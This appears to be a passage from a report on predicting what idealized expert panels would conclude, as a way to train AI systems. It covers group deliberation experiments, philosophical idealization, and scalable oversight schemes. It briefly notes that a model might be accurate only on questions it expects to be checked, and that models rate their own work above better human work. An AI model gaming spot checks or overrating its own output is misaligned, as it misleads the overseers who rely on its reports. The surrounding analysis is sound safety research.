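But people who have already formed a preference may not correct it when they hear the remaining facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read a discussion that included every fact. If the partial information had been misleading, most of them still failed to choose the right candidate. A second experiment traced this to how they judged new facts: they gave more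 credit to those that fitted their existing preference. An idealized process that adds information to an existing verdict may therefore achieve less than one that provides all the information at the start.

### Newer experiments on information and discussion

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) repeated the test with 96 people in groups of four. In one task, a group had to choose whether to evacuate to a hill or to one of two towns. Everyone knew that mud blocked the walking trails to the hill, and that the towns had supplies and could be reached by a bridge and a tunnel. One member also knew that the river was just below the bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The other two each knew part of the reason to avoid the tunnel. Only the hill, which also had a driveway,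 was safe. The groups chatted online for 15 minutes, and members earned money for right answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separated the effect of reading arguments from the effect of discussing them. Their 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the sample so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. People who read a debate between two AI models, one defending each answer, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, participants read a debate and then discussed it with one another for 3 to 10 minutes.

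The table gives the share of individuals who chose the right option, or the best-supported one in the case of the student candidates.

| Experiment | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the information from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus, misleading partial information | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| Li and colleagues | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, after reading a debate | 63.0% | 62.2% | not tested |

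Discussion clearly helped in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where a majority vote would have been useless because at least three members of a group would almost never have been right beforehand. But full information helped about twice as much as discussion. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading. Votes calculated from their answers before discussion did slightly better than discussion, reaching 65.3% when weighted by confidence, though a three-point difference could easily be chance in an experiment of this size.

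These experiments can't establish how often real panels fail. Hidden-profile tasks are designed to mislead people, and most of the participants were students or volunteers recruited online. Groups may also overlook less when they believe that a demonstrably correct answer exists. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea by having groups of students discuss a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they didn't. People most want idealized verdicts on questions like those the second set of groups thought they faced, where the available evidence doesn't seem to settle the answer.

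### Discussions that correct a shared error

The best evidence that discussion can remove a shared error comes from a much simpler task. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. The audience then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone.

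The average of just four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. This is more impressive than beating a typical individual. If *b* is the error that people share and σ² is the variance of their independent errors, the average of *n* answers has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

With 1,400 people, the second term is almost zero, so most of the remaining error must be *b*. Adding more people could not reduce *b*, but the discussions did. Navajas and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that people improved merely because they had a second chance to think. On the questions that people had not discussed, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

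The groups' answers were more accurate than those from seven formulas for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people, so better averaging alone doesn't explain their accuracy either. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest of six descriptions of how they had reached agreement.

This makes it hard to argue that shared errors generally survive discussion. But people can work out a tower's height from the number of floors, and others can easily point out a mistake in the calculation. The benefit also depended on having several separate groups, since one or two group answers were no better than the average of the same number of people's independent estimates. Members of a group moved closer to one another while the groups moved further apart, so averaging several groups cancelled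 out errors that each had reached through discussion. An idealized process with ten experts may therefore do better as two independent panels of five than as one panel of ten.

The retina study is weaker evidence of correction because the specialists' own consensus was the standard. Most of the changes were towards more severe disease, which could be because people working alone miss small lesions or because specialists in a group become more cautious. The choice between the vote and the consensus made little difference to the finished model's score. By either standard, the model had a 98.6% chance of ranking a photograph with moderate or worse disease above one without it.

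Discussion among copies of one judge may be less useful, which matters for amplification. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and instructed some copies to start from a false belief. Requiring the copies to agree cut their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When agreement wasn't required, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. The accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Li and colleagues found that groups of AI agents solved 30.1% of hidden-profile tasks, while single agents with all the facts solved 80.7%. A simple protocol for sharing information helped the groups considerably.

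Designers of an idealized process can therefore avoid some shared errors by giving everyone the facts early, mixing different kinds of judges and keeping groups separate, but they can't count on better arguments to remove the rest. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discusses debates between two AI systems in which a human judge decides which argued better. A judge who is willing to correct a bias when someone points it out could reach less biased answers. But a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would reward debaters for exploiting it, and the answers could become worse than the judge's first opinion.

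### Disputes over definitions and values

Experts can agree on everything visible in a photograph and still give it different grades. The retina specialists found that the official definitions didn't settle whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of their disagreements disappeared after they agreed on more precise definitions, but it would be misleading to call the new grades more accurate, because the old definitions had left the answer open.

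Other graders could reasonably have set the threshold elsewhere, and in one case Krause and colleagues did so themselves. For the photographs used to tune their model, they counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a reason to refer the patient to a specialist, but for the test photographs they set the limit at one. A patient with a single deposit one and a half diameters away would be referred under the first rule but not the second. Scans could show how many swollen retinas each rule misses, but not how many unnecessary referrals are worth making to avoid missing one.

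More information can resolve some disputes about values, depending on what the facts turn out to be. Suppose one clinician would continue treatment if the chance of recovery is above 5%, and another only if it is above 20%. They both estimate a patient's chance at 10%, so they disagree. If better evidence moves the estimate to 12%, they will still disagree. If the estimate moves to 30% or 2%, they will agree on what to do, though neither has changed their values. Idealization settles this kind of dispute only if it moves the estimate outside the range between their thresholds.

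According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, disagreements between individuals and cultures about which actions are good or bad would probably persist even if people knew everything, could think for as long as they liked and were free of biases. The paper suggests that an AI system should recognize such disagreements and either choose an action that is reasonable on either view or leave the question for people to discuss further.

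The simplest remedy for a predictor is to report the split instead of a single verdict. "Clinicians who accept a 5% chance would continue, and those who require 20% would stop" can be an accurate forecast when "continue" or "stop" alone is not. Moral realists, who hold that moral questions have right answers independent of anyone's opinion, can also reply that one of the clinicians may have the wrong threshold and that reflection might reveal it. But if two groups still disagree after the best deliberation anyone can arrange, pooling their idealized verdicts won't show which group is right.

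### What a fully informed person would want

An idealized verdict may also be hard to define. Philosophers encountered this problem when they tried to say what makes a person's life go well. People don't always benefit from getting what they want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. A natural response is to look at what she would want if she knew more.

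On the "full-information accounts" that Norlin (1995) summarizes, something is good for a person if, roughly, she would want it for herself after fully understanding her circumstances and vividly imagining the different lives open to her. Peter Railton, who defended an influential version in 1986, described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids instead, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. The informed self is an adviser whose wishes for the actual person take account of that person's circumstances.

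This works well for a drink, but *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the general approach is unworkable. To compare whole lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community may never have imagined living differently, and an adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't share that experience. If the adviser lives through the options in sequence, earlier lives will affect how later ones are experienced, so a different order could produce a different verdict. Erasing the memories between lives and restoring them all afterwards would avoid this, but it isn't clear how anyone would react to so many memories at once, or why that reaction should be decisive.

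Connie Rosati (1995) added that the adviser might no longer speak for the person. Appreciating some lives requires traits that would prevent someone from appreciating others, so an adviser who could appreciate them all might have a very different personality from the person's. On her view, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the wishes of such a changed adviser may not. She also objected that full-information accounts identify people with their present motivations, which may conflict with their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied to this objection by counting such ideals among a person's motivations.

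A more recent critic, who is otherwise sympathetic to this family of views, asked how anyone could choose the right kind of idealization. A novel might contain no falsehoods or errors of logic and still turn most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist's idealized self would then probably be an egoist if the idealization included reading the novel, and an altruist if it didn't. The altruist could allow only the influences they now consider legitimate, but their views about which influences are legitimate may be as ill-informed as the views they want to improve. Asking their idealized self to decide would be circular, because they would first have to choose how to idealize.

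### Verdicts that depend on the procedure

These objections are a problem when there is no independent way to check a verdict, and they are most serious when the idealized verdict is supposed to determine the right answer, as in a full-information account. They matter less for a question like whether a retina is swollen, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone would conclude. If two procedures give different verdicts about the retina, at least one verdict is wrong, and scans can show which procedure is better.

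The hidden-profile experiments show that people's conclusions can depend heavily on how information reaches them. In Stasser and Titus's study, each group had the same facts between them, but 83% of groups chose candidate A when every member had read all the facts beforehand, compared with 18% when each member had read only some. Carro and colleagues had their AI debaters write each round of arguments at the same time, because earlier research had found that taking turns can favour whoever speaks second.

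Suppose a panel of ethicists rates how much an objection damages a theory. They settle on 0.4 if they read the case for the theory first, and 0.7 if they read the objection first. A predictor that learns equally from both procedures will answer 0.55, which neither procedure produces. Averaging repeated runs of one procedure removes chance variation, but to average different procedures, somebody has to decide how much weight each deserves, and more accurate predictions don't settle that.

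One reply is to idealize in small steps, each of which people would approve given their current views. They might rest, correct factual mistakes and hear the main objections, and only then decide how to continue. Many different procedures could share these steps. An expert given another week and a better library is still recognizably the same person, so Rosati's worry about a transformed adviser hardly applies. But a modest process will probably correct fewer mistakes than a radical one. The person who proposed the small steps also conceded that even simple ones involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and each step may strengthen some at the expense of others.

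### What a pilot can reveal before training

Developers can look for these problems without training a predictor, by running the idealized process on a small sample of questions and comparing the results with the panel's ordinary votes.

| Possible problem | What to try | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts already have the information | Give them more time and material | The pooled verdicts stay the same |
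| A measurement is missing | Ask what finding would change their minds | The idealized process can't supply it |
| A shared error survives | Include questions with known answers | Deliberated verdicts are wrong as often as votes |
| The dispute is about values or definitions | Ask them to assume the same facts and definitions | They agree once definitions match, or still disagree |
| The verdict depends on the procedure | Run two reasonable procedures | The verdicts differ by more than repeated runs of one procedure do |

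The test for unchanged verdicts is the simplest because developers don't need to know the correct answers. If none of 60 randomly chosen verdicts changes, developers can be 95% confident that the process would change fewer than 5% of all such verdicts, and so would raise accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. In the 100-question example, deliberation changes 12% of a large panel's verdicts. At that rate, the chance of seeing no changes in a sample of 60 similar questions would be 0.88⁶⁰, or about 1 in 2,000.

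If many verdicts change, developers still have to find out whether the changes are improvements. Errors that the experts share are the hardest to detect because they produce no disagreement. The experts' confidence only partly indicates whether they are right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgments.

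Questions with known answers are the better test, provided they resemble the questions without known answers. Clinicians could estimate the chance of recovery for some of the other 1,068 cardiac patients in the study by Shen and colleagues, first quickly and then after a week's work, without being told what happened to them. If the slower estimates were no more accurate, there would be little reason to collect slow estimates for the 1,429 patients whose outcomes nobody will ever learn. If they were more accurate, the result might still not apply to those 1,429, because doctors may have limited treatment for the patients whose records were hardest to interpret or whose condition looked worst.

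## Whether a predictor can go beyond the deliberation it has observed

Even if a pilot shows that a week's work improves clinicians' estimates, a predictor still has to produce the improved estimates for patients whose records nobody has studied for a week. How hard this is depends on how far the target lies from the training data. Developers might have several hundred week-long verdicts and want to predict the same kind of verdict for new patients. They might have paid for only a day's work on each case and want to predict the verdicts clinicians would reach after a month. Or they might want the verdicts of doctors who understand something about the injured brain that nobody has discovered yet, in which case there are no examples to learn from.

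### Predicting what doctors would see on a scan

A model that grades retinal photographs has clearly succeeded on new questions of a familiar kind. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a model to judge from a flat photograph whether a scan would show macular edema. The training set held 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. A person had measured each retina on a cross-sectional scan, and the eye counted as having edema if the retina was at least 250 micrometres thick at its central point. The model and three retina specialists then graded the same 1,033 new photographs without the scans.

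| | Swollen eyes caught | Other eyes correctly cleared | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85% | 80% | 81% |
| Three specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% | 56–59% |

About 27% of these eyes were swollen. In a typical hundred photographs, the model would catch 23 of the 27 swollen eyes and raise about 15 false alarms, while a specialist would catch 22 or 23 and raise 36 to 40 false alarms. The last column is a poor guide by itself, since anyone who judged every eye not swollen would have been right 73% of the time.

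Doctors who have only a flat photograph of the retina judge edema by fatty deposits. Varadarajan and colleagues cite one study in which only 42% of patients with deposits had edema on a scan, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema lacked such signs. If several specialists apply the same rule, voting won't remove its mistakes. The model used a better signal near the centre of the retina. A version given only the area within one disc diameter of the centre did about as well as one given the whole photograph.

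So a model can do better than a panel's present verdicts by learning from better-informed verdicts. Two conditions made this possible: the photographs contained the missing information, and the labels came from a measurement, which made them more reliable than further opinions about the photographs would have been. Nobody knows whether the records of the 1,429 cardiac patients meet the first condition, and their labels can't meet the second.

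Even here, the model's accuracy depended on where the photographs came from. On 990 photographs from the United States, taken with another camera and graded using a different definition of swelling, it detected only 57% of swollen eyes. Human graders detected 55%. The model still raised fewer false alarms, correctly identifying 91% of the eyes without swelling, compared with 79% for the graders.

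### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Evans and colleagues tried the harder case, in which the labels are themselves judgments. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. In one task, participants judged rough numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The researchers used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth for these claims.

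For the numerical comparisons, participants had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 in which they could revise it, and a further 180 in which they could revise it again. For the political claims, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. "Slow" judgments therefore took at most about four minutes for the numerical comparisons and eight for the political claims.

The researchers then hid many of the slow judgments from the algorithms, to simulate a project that can collect only a few. In the most severe version, the algorithms saw slow judgments for 3% of the person-question pairs. The table gives the average squared error in predicting held-out slow judgments.

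| Prediction method | Political claims, all slow judgments kept | Political claims, 3% kept | Numerical comparisons, all kept | Numerical comparisons, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matching people and questions by a few hidden factors | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Copying the most similar cases | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
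| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network with steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| The average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best algorithm for political claims had only about 10% less error than always answering 50%. Evans and colleagues blamed this on their data. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Each participant gave too few answers to separate skill from noise, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also learned little from the wording of the questions.

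The regression that did best used other people's answers to the same question and not the question's wording, so it could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered. The test could not reveal this weakness, because the same questions and people could appear in both the training and test data. For future work, Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that reward extra effort more steadily, more answers per person, and far more questions, mostly with fast judgments to save money.

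### Why the truth made a poor prediction

The last two rows of the table come from methods that the researchers gave the right answers. On political claims, predicting the truth with full confidence was much worse than always saying 50%. The reason is that participants were unsure. Let *y* be the probability that a participant gave to the right answer. The confident prediction has an error of (1 − *y*)² and the 50% prediction an error of (*y* − ½)². On average, the difference between them is

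E[(1 − *y*)² − (*y* − ½)²] = ¾ − E[*y*].

In the table, this difference is 0.242 − 0.137 = 0.105, so if each claim counts as either true or false, participants gave the right answer an average probability of about 64.5%. A predictor that knew every answer would do best by saying roughly 64.5% for a true claim. Training on verdicts therefore penalizes a model for being more certain than the people it predicts, even when it is right.

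This doesn't mean that training on verdicts teaches a model false answers. A prediction of 64.5% is on the correct side of 50%, so anyone using it only to decide between true and false would be right. Knowing the truth also helped to predict people, since an average answer based on it had a lower error (0.112) than any of the algorithms. The penalty would shrink with a better panel. By the formula, confidently predicting the truth has a lower error than predicting 50% once people give the right answer an average probability above 75%.

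When people share an error, however, the best prediction of their verdict falls on the wrong side of 50%. Some results on numerical comparisons fit this. When all the slow judgments were available, other people's answers predicted a person's verdict better than the truth did, with an error of 0.098 against 0.111. Unlike the truth alone, those answers contain information about which questions are hard or misleading.

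### How many right verdicts a predictor can spoil

A real predictor will miss some of the idealized panel's corrections and invent others. In the 100-question example, let *c* be the share of the 12 correctable mistakes that the predictor corrects, and *b* the share of the 80 right verdicts that it wrongly overturns. If it leaves the other 8 mistakes alone, it scores

80(1 − *b*) + 12*c*.

A predictor that makes half of the corrections and no new mistakes scores 86, compared with 80 for a large panel's vote. That gain disappears if it also overturns 6 of the 80 right verdicts (7.5%). In general, it breaks even at *b* = 0.15*c*. Even a predictor that makes all 12 corrections scores below the vote if it overturns more than 15% of the right verdicts, because there are many more right verdicts than corrections to make.

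The usual measure of success, agreement with the idealized verdict, can hide this. The panel's present verdict already matches the idealized verdict on 88 of the 100 questions: the 80 that both get right and the 8 that both get wrong. A predictor that just repeats the present verdict would therefore reach 88% agreement without correcting anything. A predictor that makes 6 corrections and 6 new mistakes would also reach 88%, so there is a gain only if agreement exceeds that figure.

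On yes-or-no questions, a predictor improves on the panel only if it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. A well-calibrated predictor can achieve this by disagreeing only when it estimates that the panel is more likely wrong than right. A predictor that is overconfident about how deliberation would change people's minds could do worse than the panel.

### Simulated people and simulated discussions

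Some evidence suggests that language models predict such changes well. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 476 treatments from earlier experiments, such as short texts or videos intended to affect people's attitudes. In online survey experiments, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones and were as accurate as human experts' predictions. They were equally accurate for studies that came out after GPT-4's training, so the model hadn't simply memorized the results.

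These are average effects of brief treatments, which are easier to predict than how an expert's answer to one hard question would change. A high correlation also shows only that the model ranked the effects well, not that it got their sizes right. Miller reports that models reproduce the variety of human answers poorly and generalize poorly to new settings.

Training directly on human decisions has had a more disputed result. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, researchers trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted choices with up to 64% accuracy, including those of participants left out of training. In January 2026, two critics replaced questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been right for the original questions. They concluded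 that it had learned statistical shortcuts. They tested only four tasks and didn't address the results for new participants. Still, a predictor that relies on shortcuts could fail without warning when the deliberation becomes longer or the questions change.

Simulating a whole deliberation has gone worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* describes a simulation of the Korean poll on resuming a construction project, in which each agent was given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one of 498 real respondents. Before receiving any information, 57% of the real panel favoured resuming, compared with between 29% and 89% of the agents, depending on which of six models was used. Support rose slightly in the real panel after presentations and study materials, but fell in five of the six models after the agents read only short summaries of both sides' arguments. After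 three rounds of simulated debate, most agents in all six models wanted to stop the project, whereas 59.2% of the real panel wanted to resume it.

Two of the models came close to the panel's level of support after reading the summaries, but only because they had started too high and moved in the wrong direction. Comparing only the levels at that stage would have made this look like success. The agents' debates also had little effect. When each agent saw only its own earlier statements, the final shares were within 9 percentage points of those after debate.

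All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly. A model can therefore have information about a verdict that it doesn't use when it role-plays the people who reached it. The simulated session was much more limited than the real one, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators, and nobody had trained these models on recorded deliberations. The result is evidence against role-play as a substitute for deliberation, but much weaker evidence against a predictor that learns from real verdicts.

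Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave each agent a real participant's pre-discussion answer as its starting point. The task was to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Among the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching groups of agents did so 85.2% of the time, or 95.6% when the model reasoned at length before answering. To check whether the agents were just recalling a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning groups then reached full agreement 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer, so their unanimity was not a reliable sign of careful deliberation.

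Human discussions are also hard to forecast because they depend heavily on what people happen to say. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that average opinion in a room moved by 1.6 points on a ten-point scale for each additional point of support that speakers expressed, on a scale from 0 to 2. Among participants who stayed silent on the item, the shift was 1.19 points. This association may partly reflect what people already thought. But if the arguments themselves caused the shift, two similar panels could reach different verdicts because somebody raised a good point in only one of them. A predictor that sees only the question and the panel can at best forecast the average verdict across the discussions the panel might have.

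### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

Political scientists have long estimated the opinions of better-informed people without informing anyone. Their method, often called *enlightened preferences*, starts with a survey that asks people what they want, tests what they know about politics, and records characteristics such as age, income and party. A regression then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among otherwise similar people:

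Pr(support) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*k* + γ·*d*)).

Here *k* is a person's score on the knowledge test, *d* stands for the other characteristics, and the survey data determine α, β and γ. The researchers set *k* to its maximum for everyone, leave *d* unchanged, and average the resulting probabilities.

Suppose someone got three of six questions right and has a 45% chance of supporting a policy. If each further right answer multiplies the odds of support by 1.2, getting all six right would raise the odds from 0.82 to 1.41, and the chance to about 59%. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) applied this method to 2,194 people who had reported how they voted in the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. Estimated support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%.

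*The Irrational Electorate* (Bartels) describes applying the approach to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Voters' actual choices fell about halfway between their estimated informed choices and coin tosses. Most of these individual differences cancelled out in the totals, but the estimated informed result still differed from the real one by an average of three percentage points. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) found similar distortions in policy surveys. In later work that Ahlstrom-Vij summarizes, Althaus put the average shift at 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole.

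These are predictions about people who were never informed, so it matters whether the results of real deliberation match them. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the regression with deliberative polling on the same respondents and found broadly similar estimates. This is encouraging, although Althaus doubts that a few days of briefing and discussion make anyone fully informed. The two methods could give similar estimates and both miss how years of learning would change people's views.

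The main objection is that people who know more may differ in other ways too. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, an economist's blog post, gives the example of people who know a lot about reptiles and buy more of them. They probably learned about reptiles because they liked them, so teaching everyone else wouldn't create the same demand. The post treats this as less of a problem in politics, but it can arise there too. When one political scientist used several techniques to reduce the biases from comparing different people at a single time, the estimated effect of information often fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier size. If the same correction applied to the British example, the 5.1-point shift would shrink to between 1.3 and 2.6 points.

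Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant. Ahlstrom-Vij holds party and religion fixed so that the simulated voter is still recognizably the same person, but leaves out authoritarian attitudes because knowledge might change how people express them. This choice is part of defining the idealized verdict, and researchers can't make it from the data alone.

The method has a more basic limit when applied to an expert panel, because it can learn only from differences between people. It could estimate what a junior doctor would say with a senior colleague's knowledge. But on the 12 correctable questions in the example, the least and best informed experts all give the same wrong answer. Regressing their answers on their knowledge would give a slope of zero, so setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum would not correct any of the 12 mistakes. To correct them, a predictor needs examples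 of experts changing their minds on similar questions.

### Deliberation longer than any on record

If developers have verdicts after ten minutes, an hour and a day, they might extrapolate the trend to predict the verdict after longer deliberation. This often works for confidence. In the data of Evans and colleagues, many people began at 50% and moved towards one answer as they thought for longer. Extrapolation works badly for the corrections that matter most, because a person following a mistaken argument also grows more confident until they notice the mistake.

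Suppose an expert's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 on each of two questions. After a month, it might be 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, because the expert has learned of a hidden flaw. The first three numbers are the same in both cases, so a predictor could anticipate the reversal only by understanding the question well enough to suspect the flaw.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious method, in which someone gives a powerful predictor a record of a researcher starting a project and asks what an observer would see a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict the researcher's progress. This could save a year of work if the model can reach the result faster. But if the researcher would have spent the year on a calculation that has no shortcut, the model must either do the calculation or guess.

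Christiano's scheme relies less on extrapolation because people keep running the real process on 1% of the questions. With 10,000 questions and two days' work on each, this takes 200 working days instead of 20,000. The model also learns from the new answers. To keep the checked questions relevant, Christiano has the model predict which sub-questions people will ask while they work and draws the training questions from those predictions. The selection must also be random in a way the model can't predict, because the model might otherwise be accurate only on the questions it predicted would be checked.

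If the model is wrong about 2% of the verdicts, 100 random checks will find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Spot checks are much less likely to catch rare errors. A single crucial question has a 99% chance of not being checked.

Checks that last two days also can't test a forecast of a year's deliberation. One way round this is amplification, in which the person doing the check can consult the model. Each round then supplies real examples slightly beyond the previous ones, so the model never has to extrapolate far at once.

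If developers let a model deliberate for a long time, they have good reason not to rely on its own judgment of whether the result is better than the experts' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. If a predictor rates its own forecast of a year's deliberation highly, that is therefore weak evidence that experts would reach the same conclusion.

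### Experts who know what nobody knows

Asking a language model for the verdict of neurologists who fully understand recovery from coma is much easier than making it predict those neurologists rather than someone who writes as if they existed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor receives only observations, such as text, and infers the state of the world most likely to have produced them. If it receives a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area and has little other information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If its data also show that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer an earthquake instead.

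An implausible condition can therefore produce a strange prediction even from a model that reasons perfectly. Suppose the chance that neurologists solve the problem this year is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that somebody publishes a fictional or mistaken announcement of a solution is 1 in 100. If a real solution would certainly lead to an announcement, the probability that a given announcement is real is about

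0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%.

A good predictor that continues such an announcement will therefore produce fiction or error 99% of the time. Adding details to make the experts sound wiser may not help if novelists and frauds would add the same details. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model may predict text written by another AI system. A request for the next twenty years of findings in neurology could easily lead it to do so, because the model may assign a high probability to AI doing much of that work.

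Even a model that does predict genuine experts can't supply a missing measurement. Doctors with a scan would be certain about each of the retinas that look alike and of which 30% are swollen. A model that imitates their style by sampling a confident answer would say "swollen" 30% of the time at random, and would be wrong in

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of cases. A model that answers 30% every time has half the squared error, 0.21, and makes plain that it doesn't know. For questions like these, developers should ask for a probability and distrust a vivid account of what the better-informed experts concluded.

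If the model has learned something that no expert knows, however, predicting an expert who knows the right answer amounts to giving the model's own best answer. No panel can supply examples of such verdicts, so training would have to rely on the model generalizing correctly from questions that people can check, or learning more than its weak supervisor's labels contain.

### Holding back the longest deliberations

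Developers can test how far a predictor extrapolates before they depend on it. They could start with the masking used by Evans and colleagues, but those algorithms always saw some slow judgments during training. A stricter test would train the predictor without any verdicts from the longest deliberation.

For example, a panel could work on 400 questions and record its verdict after ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week. The model trains on the first three verdicts for 300 of the questions. For each of the other 100, it sees the verdicts up to a day and has to predict the week-long one. Its error then needs two comparisons. One comes from simply repeating the day-long verdict, and the other from a copy of the model that also trained on week-long verdicts for the 300 questions. The share of the possible improvement that the model recovers is

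(error of repeating − error of predictor) / (error of repeating − error of the copy).

If the three errors are 0.060, 0.045 and 0.030, the model recovers half of the difference between the first and the last. A result near zero would mean that the model has learned nothing useful about where another six days of deliberation would lead, and a negative result would mean that its forecasts increase the error.

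The same data allow easier versions of the test. A model can train on ten-minute verdicts and predict the verdicts reached after an hour, or train on verdicts up to an hour and predict those reached after a day. If it recovers 60% of the improvement at an hour, 40% at a day and 10% at a week, its forecast for a month would be unreliable.

No question should appear in both training and testing, and the model mustn't have read the outcome elsewhere, as the models in the Korean simulation had. Hewitt suggests an archive of unpublished studies for a similar purpose. Some questions should have known answers, as in a pilot. A second panel should also spend a week on some of the questions, because if two panels often disagree after the same process, even a perfect predictor will miss many of their verdicts.

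The main obstacle to testing this is the amount of expert time required. If the extra days change 12% of verdicts, 100 test questions will contain about 12 changes. A model that predicts 6 of them correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. With 1,000 test questions and 60 of 120 changes predicted, the range narrows to about 41% to 59%, but five experts each spending a week on every question would need roughly a century of working time in total.

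Developers could choose questions on which they expect people to change their minds, as long as they also include enough ordinary ones to see how many right verdicts the model overturns. They could also shorten the steps to a minute, ten minutes and two hours. Existing polls offer some cheaper data. *DeliberationBench* reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls. But a before-and-after comparison covers only one length of deliberation, so it can show whether a model predicts the change, but not whether it can predict a longer process than any it has seen. If a model recovers about the same share of the improvement at every step up to a week, developers have some reason to trust its forecast for two weeks, but much less for a year.

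## Whether people can verify what the idealized panel would conclude

A predictor may accurately forecast what the panel would conclude after a week's work, but the panel could still be wrong. If the predictor indicates that the experts would reverse their answer to some question, how well people can check the new answer depends mostly on the question.

### Four kinds of check

- *A mechanical check* is a fixed procedure that needs no judgment, such as multiplying two primes to see whether they give the challenge number.
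- *A later outcome* settles the question by observation. A scan shows whether a retina is swollen, and a telescope showed where Neptune was.
- *An argument followed step by step* lets a reader accept a conclusion because every step holds. This was enough for three experts to see that a premise about an aunt's beliefs contains no "ought".
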